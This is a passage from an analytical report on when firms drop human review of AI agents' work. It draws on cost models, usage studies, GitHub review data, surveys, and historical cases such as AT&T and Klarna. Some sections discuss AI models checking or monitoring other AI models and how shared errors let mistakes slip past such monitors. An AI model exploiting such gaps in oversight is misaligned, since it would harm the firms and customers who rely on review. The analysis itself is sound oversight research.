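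Skimming can also be in the firm's interest. Suppose a $5 glance at a software change catches 30% of errors and a $30 reading catches 50%. If errors in an unreviewed change cost the insurer $25 on average, the glance saves $7.50, which is more than it costs, but the thorough reading saves only $12.50, which is less than it costs. A firm may therefore have people skim everything for a long time before it drops review completely.

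However, the reviewer's interests can differ from the firm's. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can give a task to an AI and then decides how hard to check the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, but the effort is a burden on the worker. In their example, the AI is right 65% of the time. Their equations imply that, among workers of middling speed with the same incentives, one with a checking skill of 1 catches 58% of the AI's errors, one with a skill of 0.5 catches 40%, and one with a skill below about 0.18 doesn't check at all.

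If the AI were right 95% of the time, even the worker with a skill of 1 would stop checking, because errors would be too rare to justify the effort. Only 5 errors per hundred tasks would get past the worker, down from about 15. But d would be zero, so a firm's measurement of d with the older AI would be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in ability can determine whether a worker does every task by hand or delegates them all. A firm that requires review may therefore have some staff who check carefully and others who don't check at all.

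### AI that checks AI

Since people are slow and miss many errors, firms can have a second AI model check the first. This costs so little that it nearly always pays. An AI review that costs 10 cents and catches only 40% of errors is worth adding even for invoices, where it saves 20 cents.

It is much less clear whether the firm can then drop the human reviewer. Suppose the insurer adds an AI reviewer that catches 90% of wrong refusals and is equally likely to catch any of them. The share of refusals that are wrong would fall from 5% to 0.5%. A human review would then prevent only $60 of harm, counting everyone's losses, which is less than its $100 cost.

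But the two models may share errors, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Suppose that half of the wrong refusals come from an error both models make, so the AI reviewer catches none of them, and that it catches 90% of the other half. Then 2.75% of refusals are still wrong. A human review would prevent $330 of harm, so dropping it would be a serious mistake. Adding more AI reviewers that make the same error couldn't bring the share of wrong refusals below 2.5%.

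Catalini and colleagues include this problem in their model. When firms use AI to verify AI, verification looks cheaper and more work appears to be verified, but the errors that the AIs share make agents drift further from what people want. Catalini and colleagues assume this effect is large but don't measure it.

Indirect evidence supports their worry. Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model is a poor judge of a similar model. Jarmak points out that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same mistaken assumption into each. But human reviewers share some of the agent's errors too, for example when a misleading document fools both. The choice between human and AI review depends on how many of the agent's errors each would catch, and a firm can find that out only by having people check some of the outputs that the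 AI reviewer passed.

An AI monitor can also decide which outputs a person sees, but it has to be very accurate if errors are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. A person then receives 800 real problems and about 10,000 false alarms. At $2 per review, the firm still pays only about $27 for each real problem flagged, compared with $2,000 if people reviewed every action. But more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, so the reviewer may get used to dismissing them.

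### Measuring errors before dropping review

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to decide when a firm can release AI output without human review. They assume one AI generates an answer and another gives it a score. If the score is below a threshold, the first AI tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. If no attempt passes, a person does the task.

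The firm runs this system on pilot tasks, and experts mark the answers that pass as right or wrong. A statistical test then checks, for each combination of threshold and maximum attempts, whether the error rate is convincingly below the firm's tolerance. The test is stricter when there are more combinations, since one of them might otherwise pass by luck. The firm adopts the approved combination that releases the most answers. If none is approved, people keep doing all the tasks.

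In the simplest case, experts have to mark 59 answers and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that a single rule's error rate is below 5%. The number is 59 because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Halving the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance requires about four times as many expert judgements. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this in general, however much AI output it uses, because that output doesn't show which answers an expert would reject.

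They tried the method on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. As the experts' judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, which still left about three quarters for people to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from the AI verifier either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers. This is direct evidence that an AI verifier's scores can be a poor basis for dropping review until people have tested them.

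The guarantee holds only while the AI system and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a firm that switches to a new model has to repeat the pilot. The firm also has to choose the tolerance. It can take this from the inequality, since review stops paying for itself when p falls below r/(d·s·H). The tolerance is 5% for the insurer's invoices. For its refusals, it is 8.3% if the insurer counts only its own losses, but 0.83% if it counts the customers' losses in full. If a pilot found that 3% of refusals were wrong, an insurer counting only its own losses would therefore conclude that it could stop reviewing them, even though each $100 review would still prevent $360 of harm on average.

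## What usage data show about unreviewed agent work

When p·d·s·H < r, a review costs the firm more than it saves. Evidence on whether firms drop such reviews comes mostly from AI companies' records of how people use their models, with some from public software projects and surveys.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two datasets. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email) on the company's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't tell which calls belong to the same piece of work. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, but people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

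To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls. Claude read each call and the conversation before it, then judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Both figures are less reassuring than they look. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, a conversation might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Involvement also doesn't guarantee review, since an engineer who typed the original request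 may never look at the command that the agent ran.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, not tasks. If the insurer's agent takes 199 steps to read files and compare records and then makes one payment, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but every run includes one. Anthropic notes that its sample over-represents work with many tool calls, such as repeated edits to files, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible step could be much higher.

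### Less human involvement in harder work

People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% in the most complex. Anthropic's examples of the most complex tasks are writing a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, and finding zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker.

This result runs against the routine forecast, in which people leave rule-following work to the machine and supervise work that takes judgement, because writing a compiler takes far more judgement than most one-line edits. However, complex work can still be routine, as weaving intricate patterns on the Jacquard loom was, and a one-line edit may require an hour of investigation. The result is good evidence against the common idea that people stop supervising easy tasks first, but weaker evidence against the routine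 forecast, because Anthropic did not rate whether tasks follow explicit rules.

Both examples of complex work can also be graded. Software can test a compiler on programs whose correct results are known, and an exploit either gets into the target system or doesn't. If these examples are typical, the pattern fits the forecast from reinforcement learning better than the forecast from the routine task framework.

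Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. At five seconds per approval, a person would spend 15 seconds on a task with three steps and more than half an hour on one with 400. If this explanation is right, people would stop approving each step of a long task whether or not it was routine.

The other explanation is that experienced users bring the complex tasks and also give agents more freedom. Suppose that people are involved in 90% of new users' actions and 60% of experienced users' actions, whatever the task. If new users account for 90% of the actions in simple tasks but only 23% in complex ones, the overall figures are 87% and 67%, as in the study, even though neither group treats complex tasks differently. Anthropic can't test this explanation on its API data because it doesn't know how experienced the people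 behind the calls are.

Timing may also add to the gap. Claude judged each action from the conversation up to that point, so it could not see a review at the end. If an engineer read a finished compiler line by line, Claude may still have counted the hundreds of actions that produced it as having no human involved.

Anthropic also grouped similar actions and had Claude rate their autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Some of the most autonomous groups look routine and do little harm when they go wrong, such as sending meeting reminders (7.6 for autonomy, 1.7 for risk) and watching an inbox for urgent messages (7.5 and 1.7). Retrieving patients' medical records is also fairly routine, but it scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An agent that fetches a record on request scores low for autonomy because it is following an instruction, whether or not anyone checks that it fetched the right one,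 so these scores are weak evidence that the stakes matter more than how routine the task is. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

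Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, which may be right. But these users still let 91% of turns run without interrupting, and many interruptions have little to do with checking. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. That rate could mean either that they watch closely and seldom find a problem or that they seldom watch.

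The trends may have other causes. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people who never liked the default approvals and turned them off.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions bring a person back to the work only when Claude recognises that it is unsure, so it won't ask about an invoice it has confidently misread.

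The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. A forecaster who knew only the release dates and abilities of new models would therefore have had trouble predicting when users would let them run longer.

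OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Use was also growing faster among non-developers than among developers. This matters for review because an accountant who asks for a program may be able to check the totals it produces but not the code.

### The same task in different products

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale of 1 to 5 in conversations that produced different kinds of output. Ratings were lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions, while apps, websites, games and presentations had some of the highest.

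The work with the clearest rules scored lowest for autonomy, but the scale measures how much there was to decide. A calculation leaves almost nothing to decide, so it scores low even if nobody ever looks at the answer. The low scores therefore don't by themselves show another reversal of the routine forecast.

Comparing the same output across products is more informative. Claude Code had higher ratings than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About a third of this difference arose because people make different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more of the work on the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

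Better models don't fully explain the difference. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the other conversations. But among conversations with the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The users may also differ, since someone who writes a blog post in a coding tool is probably a programmer used to delegating.

A forecast for "writing a blog post" that doesn't name the product would therefore average over two different ways of working. It would also be a forecast about delegation rather than human review. A person who went through 13 rounds has presumably read some of the drafts, but a person who typed one prompt may still read the post carefully before publishing it.

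### What "automated" means in business use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified 77% of business use through the API as automation and 12% as augmentation, in which people refine work with Claude, learn from it or ask it for feedback. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported a similar automation share, about three quarters, using data from November 2025. These figures do not show that three quarters of the work businesses give Claude runs without human review.

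The automation share doesn't measure how much work goes unreviewed, because automation includes both "directive" use, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user responds to the results as needed. Directive use made up 64% of API use in November, and feedback loops, the rest of automation, made up about a tenth. In some feedback loops a person has evidently looked at the output, though on an API the "user" can also be a program.

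Even directive use may end in human review. Suppose the insurer's software sends Claude a claim and Claude replies with a proposed payment. The software could pay the customer immediately or put the proposal in a claims handler's queue. Anthropic's record would be the same in both cases, because it consists of one prompt and one response. Appel and colleagues write that the output of such systems goes directly to "end users or downstream systems", and a downstream system may well include a person who approves the output.

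These reports also rate automation separately from autonomy. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as highly automated but low in autonomy, because it leaves Claude few decisions. Both ratings would be the same whether a firm had a bilingual employee check every translation or none.

Some indirect evidence suggests that firms check or filter much of this output. Anthropic had Claude estimate how often it had succeeded, and Claude put the rate at 49% for API use and 67% for conversations in the Claude app. If half the results were failures, a firm that passed them all on would soon get complaints. But Claude was judging from a single exchange, so it may have marked a step as a failure when a later step completed the work.

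These records also miss work that runs unreviewed. Building and maintaining invoice-processing systems made up 0.24% of API use in November. If Claude wrote a matching program for the insurer and the program then approved a million invoices, Anthropic's data would include the programming but none of the approvals. The clerks would have stopped checking invoices, even though the program isn't an agent.

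The share of unreviewed work could be well below the 27% of tool calls that Claude classified as having no human involved, because people may have reviewed some of that work later. It could also be well above 27%, because some people who were nominally involved may never have looked at the work. A researcher would have to link each agent's actions to the firm's approval records to measure the share.

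### Reviews of agents' code on GitHub

Software leaves a better record of later review because many teams discuss and approve changes in public. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the histories of GitHub projects that had received pull requests from coding agents. The dataset includes agents from several companies, so it is a useful check on Anthropic's data.

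The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for pull requests by people stayed at about 14%. Agents improved greatly over this period, so a forecast that review would decline as agents got better would have been wrong for these projects. A minority of projects may account for much of the early rate, because the median project left almost no agent pull requests unreviewed in any month.

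More review doesn't necessarily mean more careful review. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more changes reach a reviewer but reviewers give them less attention.

The reviewer is also often the person who asked for the change. On average across projects, that person was the only human in the discussion for 40% of agents' pull requests, and somebody else took part in only 25%. For pull requests by people, somebody other than the author took part in 48%. A review by the person who invoked the agent is independent if the agent counts as the author, but if the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot follows the second, stricter interpretation.

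In projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues also found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The researchers suggest that teams decide what to review by perceived risk, as the inequality would predict, and a bad test usually does less immediate harm than a bad fix. But writing tests may also be more routine than finding faults, which could explain the same ordering.

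The share of human-written pull requests that went unreviewed varied only from 8% to 14% across types of change. If the type of task alone made review unnecessary, we would expect teams to skip review for human-written tests too. They may keep it because reviewing a colleague's code also spreads knowledge through the team, a benefit the inequality leaves out.

The amount of review also depends on whether machines count as reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agents' pull requests received some review. Agents alone did 58% of those reviews, people alone did 8%, and both took part in 34%. People therefore took part in recorded reviews of about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent. Agarwal and colleagues' figures imply much more human review, but the two studies count it differently,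 and in both, people could have read changes without commenting.

An approval is just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests by agents. Of those merged, 15.4% required visible involvement from a reviewer, who either gave the agent feedback or changed the code. The other 85% could include both good changes that someone read carefully and changes that someone approved at a glance. Codex and Cursor had more pull requests merged without interaction than Copilot and Devin, but this partly reflects the projects that use each agent.

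### What developers and managers report

Little office work leaves a public record like GitHub's, so researchers have to ask the people involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 case studies and a survey with 306 responses between April and November 2025. Of these responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot, most often in technology, finance and corporate services.

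In that group, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Neither figure measures how often people review agents' work. Ten steps may be enough for an agent to read a claim, check the policy and propose a payment, so the person could be approving either small steps or the finished output. Human evaluation can mean that experts judge test cases before launch, and the live outputs could then go unreviewed.

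The interviews are more informative. Even agents for outside customers typically supported human experts, who made the final check. Teams also said they introduced agents inside the company first, where errors did less harm and people were more available to oversee the agents. That choice depends on the potential harm and the effort of review, and a team could make it for both routine and non-routine tasks.

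Most teams (70%) used an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its weights, so their agents had only the training that the model's developer had provided. Whether the insurer's own claims are gradeable therefore makes little difference to its agent unless somebody trains a model on similar claims.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and they advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams with successful agents may also have been more willing to participate. The agents in the study date from 2025, when models could work alone for much less time than they can now.

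A survey from October 2026 suggests that firms have since become less strict. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. The survey appears to come from Illumio, whose vice-president provides the article's expert commentary. Illumio sells security software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it stands to gain if firms believe that agents have too much access.

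The 70% is a share of organisations, not of actions. A firm that lets agents only reset passwords counts the same as one that lets them make any change. So people could still be involved in most of what agents do, as they are in Anthropic's data. The figure also concerns approval in advance, which a firm could replace with checks afterwards. However, only 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so the remaining organisations can't be sure of checking everything later.

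Roughly three in ten organisations say they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. An investigation is non-routine in the 2003 sense, because someone has to work out what happened. If these answers reflect what firms do, a task doesn't have to be routine for firms to drop review. But the survey measured willingness, and IT managers may be more relaxed when answering a survey than they would be about their own live systems.

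Firms that use agents very heavily may have to leave some output unread. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents in interactive use at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that make agents' work more visible and by monitoring the pipelines agents run in.

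That estimate is the time it would take to read everything, so it doesn't show how much employees do read. If an employee costs 30 euros an hour and works 40 hours a week, reading everything would cost 600 euros a week. Anthropic may be an early example of what other firms will face, but it is an AI company that has reorganised its work around agents. An insurer whose agents produce an hour's reading a week for each employee could have people read all of it for 30 euros per employee per week.

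## How firms' organisation and products set the amount of review

Suppose two insurers use the same agent to match the same kinds of invoices. One has a clerk approve every match, and the other reviews none. The agent errs equally often for both, and a wrong payment costs them the same, so a forecast based only on the task would be wrong about one of them. Comparing the cost of a review with the errors it prevents explains part of the difference, since one insurer's clerks may check faster or more carefully. But a firm may never make that comparison, or may find that changing its procedures costs more than it would save.

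### The setting a product comes with

The company that makes an agent decides whether it asks permission by default. Claude Code asks before every action unless the user changes the setting, so engineers who never open the settings approve every step without having decided to. The same engineers would approve nothing if their firm had bought an agent that acts first and keeps a log.

People seem to move away from a default slowly. Even very experienced Claude Code users often keep some approvals. They may value them, or they may never have thought about the setting. Anthropic could test which it is by turning auto-approve on by default for a random half of new users, since any lasting difference between the two halves would come from the default.

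Products also change after a firm buys them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude Code generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. The increase may be partly because employees were giving it more complex tasks. Still, a firm can end up with less human involvement just by installing updates, without anyone there deciding to reduce it.

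Many firms use the same few products, so one new default can change how thousands of them review a task. Suppose a maker of invoice software raises the default discrepancy its product accepts without review from 1% to 3%. Clerks at every firm that kept the default would stop seeing invoices with discrepancies between those two figures. Small firms seldom have anyone to adjust such settings, so a forecaster might learn more about their review from the software's release notes than from a description of the task.

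### The cost of rebuilding a workflow

An engineer can turn off a permission prompt in seconds. Taking a clerk's approval out of the payment process is a project. The payment software may require the clerk's login, suppliers may be used to telephoning the clerk, and someone has to build a queue for exceptions and set up a sampled audit. If F is the cost of all this and N is the number of outputs the firm expects to handle before it next replaces the system, dropping the review pays only when

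N · (r − p·d·s·H) > F

The part in brackets is what the firm saves on each output by dropping review, minus the loss from errors that a reviewer would have caught. In the earlier invoice example, a review costs $2 and prevents 40 cents of loss, so dropping it saves $1.60. Suppose F is $80,000. An insurer with 500,000 invoices a year recovers that amount in about five weeks, but one with 10,000 invoices a year needs five years. If the small insurer expects to replace its software within two years, it should keep the clerk, even though each review loses money. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay the end of review by giving firms a reason to wait for the next system.

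A fixed cost also favours handing over whole jobs instead of single tasks. Suppose the clerk does five tasks, and having an agent do each one unreviewed would save the insurer $30,000 over the life of the system. If rebuilding the process costs $80,000 regardless of how many tasks are handed over, moving one task loses $50,000, while moving all five gains $70,000. The insurer may therefore do nothing for years and then hand over all five at once. A forecast that scored each task separately would miss both the delay and the sudden change.

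While the clerk still does some of the work, checking the agent takes little effort, because the clerk knows the suppliers and is already at the desk. Once the whole job is gone, whoever checks the agent has to learn the background first, so r goes up.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives some support to this account. Researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. According to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article on the study, these changes included new roles, rebuilt approval processes and whole departments reorganised around a model. Tools that fitted into the working day without changing anyone's job, such as help with presentations, tended to bring little benefit. However, this evidence comes from interviews, and managers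 who have reorganised a department have a reason to say it was worthwhile.

### AT&T and its telephone operators

The best-documented example of these costs is AT&T's slow replacement of its telephone operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines why it took so long. AT&T was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and operators at one time made up more than half of its workforce.

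Connecting a local call was routine work in the 2003 sense. When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit on a switchboard, and the operator asked for the number and plugged a cord into the right socket. Inventors had a machine for this by the end of the 1880s, and some of AT&T's smaller rivals soon used automatic switches. AT&T began to adopt them widely only in the late 1910s. By 1940 it had mechanised more than half of the American telephone network, but it did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

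Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation was difficult because so much else at AT&T depended on the switchboard. Customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them. The company had to change its numbers and directories and find another way to record calls for billing. It also had to make the new exchanges work with the old ones, so that customers with dials could call people whose exchanges still had operators. Automation began only once AT&T had adapted both the machines and its own organisation.

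Even then, automatic switching saved money only in large markets. In a big city with many exchanges, one call could need two operators, so operators' work grew faster than the number of customers. In a small town, a few operators could handle every call, and the equipment cost more than it saved. AT&T installed the machines in smaller places as costs fell and local networks grew.

The routine task framework would have correctly predicted that machines would take over this task, but would have been little help in working out when. For decades, one company used people for the task in some towns and machines in others.

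The comparison with agents is imperfect. AT&T had to install equipment in thousands of buildings, whereas an insurer can start using an agent in an afternoon, so the delays should be shorter now. The case is also mainly about who did the work, with a small change in who checked it. An operator could notice and correct a wrong connection, but customers who dialled for themselves had to realise the mistake and try again.

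### Managers who impose it and staff who experiment

*Working with AI* describes three ways firms adopt AI: top-down automation, bottom-up experiments by staff, and reorganisation around AI. The route affects review because it determines who has the authority to drop a check.

Managers can remove an approval step for a whole department, but staff may not cooperate. One law firm's central team built automations that the people they were meant for hardly used, according to AI Founders. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report on the same interviews, describes firms that shelved working automation because staff objected, the work was unevenly divided or the firm had not provided the necessary support. Some went back to doing the work by hand. People in those firms continued to look at every case, for reasons unrelated to whether the agent could do the task or how serious an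 error would be.

When staff adopt AI by themselves, nobody may know what needs checking. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes one interviewee, a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience, who built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned only from Claude that it was written in Python. The inspector could judge whether the readings looked plausible but could hardly have reviewed the code. Managers also can't decide how carefully someone should check a report if they don't know that an agent wrote it. At another company, an executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs.

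Staff who experiment with an agent can stop reading its drafts, but they usually can't remove anyone else's approval. An operations director in hospitality told the researchers that individuals have no authority to change how work gets done. A claims handler might stop checking the summaries an agent writes, while the payments department still approves every payment. We expect bottom-up adoption to produce many unreviewed drafts and small tools, and top-down adoption to produce fewer but larger changes, such as a payment process without a clerk.

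Firms that reorganise around AI sometimes add review. At some law firms, junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors develop the judgement they would once have gained by writing the drafts. Because this review also trains juniors, it could be worth keeping even if the drafts were almost always right.

Executives told the news site Axios that most companies have bought AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next (Peck 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). The review these companies do today may be left over from before they had the tools.

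### When reviewers run short

Firms differ in how many people they have who can check an agent's work. In the interviews at the 58 companies, the obstacle mentioned most often was having too much AI output to review. AI Founders cites a count of 49 mentions of this problem, 43 of resistance from staff, 42 of the need for expert checking and testing, and only four of regulation. These are counts of mentions, so they don't show how many firms had each problem. In about 5% of the uses the researchers recorded, checking took up all the time the AI had saved.

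Anthropic's October study of its own workforce measures the shortage inside one company. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that Wilmers and colleagues drew on staff records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages, hiring managers' scorecards and 17 interviews. Agents worked six hours for every employee hour across the company in August, and 19 in the research organisation, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum.

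These agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. People were not necessarily checking work during that time, since an agent also waits while its user is in a meeting or thinking about what to ask for next. An idle agent may cost very little, and Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

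The time needed to read everything the agents wrote is a better measure of how far review has become impossible. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of the hours needed to read one week of an employee's agent output: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, enough to occupy more than ten full-time readers.

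These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is far too fast for finding faults in code, but a reviewer can skip much of an agent's intermediate work, such as abandoned attempts. The differences between departments are more informative than the totals. One company, using one family of models, could have people read everything agents wrote in marketing but far from everything in engineering.

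When reviewers are scarce, a review costs more than the reviewer's wages for the time it takes. Suppose an engineer costs $60 an hour and takes half an hour to read a change. If the engineer could have used that half hour to instruct waiting agents and produce $150 of work, the review cost r is $150 rather than the $30 in wages. Two firms that pay the same wages can therefore face very different review costs, depending on how many agents each employee directs.

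People with limited attention can also spend it on the wrong outputs. An engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger, according to Hochstein. If agents don't indicate what is at stake, users may answer requests in the order they arrive and miss an important one. Employees have tried to automate part of this work, for example with an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

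### Does less attention mean worse work?

Wilmers and colleagues also checked whether quality had suffered. According to the Korean summary, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Coworkers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code that people wrote.

This is useful evidence against the idea that agents were filling the company's software with obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence that review is unnecessary. Engineers may have caught the agents' worst errors before the code went in, which would make the similar rates partly a result of review. Changes are also reversed only when somebody notices a problem, and people may notice fewer problems in code they have never read. The researchers also acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random. A better test would be to skip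 review for a random sample of low-risk changes and follow them for a year.

Both this study and *Working with AI* come from Anthropic, which sells agents. All the companies interviewed were its customers, and a firm that had tried Claude and given up was probably less likely to take part. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, outside researchers questioned the motives behind the October study and its framing because Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon afterwards. Anthropic gains if readers believe that agents do a great deal of work and that people hold them back. But other sources support its finding about review.

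Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by completed items in the firms' project-tracking systems, rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

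Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These firms apparently kept reviewing and let the queue grow. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI faced the same problem and stopped requiring people to read the code. Both groups were writing software, so the type of task can't explain the difference. A new product with few outside users can survive errors that an established company's customers would not accept, and Lopopolo's team had built its whole process around agents from the start.

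The supply of reviewers also depends on earlier hiring decisions. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. In the 2025 survey, some of its engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to write and critique code. If many companies stop hiring juniors, those that continue may be among the few with enough experienced reviewers some years later, and could review work that their rivals lack the staff to check.

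### Rivals' speed

Review takes time, and a delay loses a firm more sales when a rival is faster. If a software change waits two days for a reviewer and each day's delay loses the firm $40 in sales, the wait adds $80 to the $30 cost of the review itself. The firm might have kept the review when its competitors were equally slow.

Competition may lead each firm to drop a check that it would have preferred everyone to keep. Suppose two insurers both take a day to review claims, and customers don't mind. If one starts to pay instantly, it attracts customers, and the other has to follow or lose business. Both end up paying more claims by mistake, and neither has an advantage.

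There is little direct evidence of how often competition on speed forces firms to drop human review. An Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible", but one remark from an AI company is weak evidence about insurers. Insurers also seem able to pay quickly with or without review. Lemonade pays some claims too fast for a person to look, while Allianz's staff in Australia approve each food claim within five minutes. If few customers care about the difference between ten seconds and five minutes, competition won't force Allianz to drop the approval.

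### Klarna's partial return to people

Firms also compete on quality, which can lead them to bring people back. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved a customer's problem in under two minutes, down from 11.

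In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

Klarna kept the assistant and gave it more to do, though many accounts described the company as abandoning AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. The change was that dissatisfied customers could reach a person more easily.

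That is different from having people review the assistant's answers. A customer who gets a wrong but convincing answer has no reason to ask for a person, so the mistake goes uncorrected. The case is therefore evidence that firms can go too far in replacing people and then correct this, but not that they restore human review. It also shows how much a firm's view of an assistant depends on what the firm measures. Klarna's early figures on speed and volume made the assistant look like a clear success, and the task itself did not change between the two announcements.

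### What engineers choose to hand over

The 2025 study of Anthropic's engineers is this report's best evidence for forecasting by task. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents tended to give Claude work that was easy to check, low-stakes, well defined or boring. One said Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They kept for themselves strategic decisions and design work that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation.

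The first two criteria match the review inequality closely, since easy checking means a low r and low stakes mean a low H. The inequality has no term for boredom. A dull task can have high stakes, and a firm would not want its engineers to hand over such a task just because they dislike it. Dull tasks are often repetitive, so they resemble routine work, but an engineer may also delegate a tedious search for a fault that no rule could have found.

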